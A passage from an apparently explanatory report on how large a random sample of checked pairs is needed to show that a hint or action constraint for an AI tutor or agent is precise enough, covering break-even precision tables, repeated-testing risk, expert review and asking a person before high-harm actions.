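n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(break-even precision).

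Finding one harmful pair doesn't have to rule out release, but the sample must then be larger.

| L | Break-even precision | Sample needed with no harmful pairs | Sample needed with one harmful pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.3% | 17 | 27 |
| 50 | 98.0% | 152 | 241 |
| 500 | 99.8% | 1,500 | 2,375 |

At about 47 seconds per pair, two judges would need a combined total of around four hours for 152 pairs and 39 hours for 1,500. The smallest samples take the least time, but they can easily reject an adequate constraint. For example, a constraint with a true precision of 90% is good enough for L = 5, but it has only a 17% chance of producing no errors in 17 pairs. A larger sample that allows for several errors would be less likely to reject it.

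The project should choose L, the sample size and the permitted number of errors before anyone sees the results. If the constraint fails, the workers or experts can improve it, but the next test needs a new random sample. Repeated testing also makes a pass less reliable, because a constraint right at the break-even point has up to a 5% chance of passing each test, and so up to a 23% chance of passing at least one of five.

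One-sided explanation doesn't meet even the lowest of these standards on the published evidence. Its 87% is above the break-even point for L = 5, but the interval reaches down to 62%. At 62%, release would be justified only if the harm from a bad hint were less than about 1.6 times the benefit of a good one. A project could reasonably use L = 5 for confusing hints and a much higher value for hints that teach something false, with a separate sample for each kind.

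If the constraint isn't good enough, the easiest remedy may be for experts to confirm what it permits, as Mandel and colleagues proposed for Riddle Books. One expert would need about 73 hours to read all 5,600 permitted pairs. That is practical for a tutor that will use the same hints for years, and the expert can start with the pairs that most children would see. Expert review doesn't work for an agent whose states never recur, because there is no list to read.

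Sampling also can't establish the precision that very severe harms require. Suppose an agent will take 1,000 actions and the project accepts at most a 1% chance that any of them causes a disaster. Precision would have to be about 99.999%, and showing this with 95% confidence would take some 300,000 checked pairs with no errors. For actions that could cause such harm, such as large payments or the deletion of records, the agent should ask a person each time if it can wait for the answer. A self-driving car at speed can't wait, so its developers shouldn't allow it on the road if its constraint misses the threshold.
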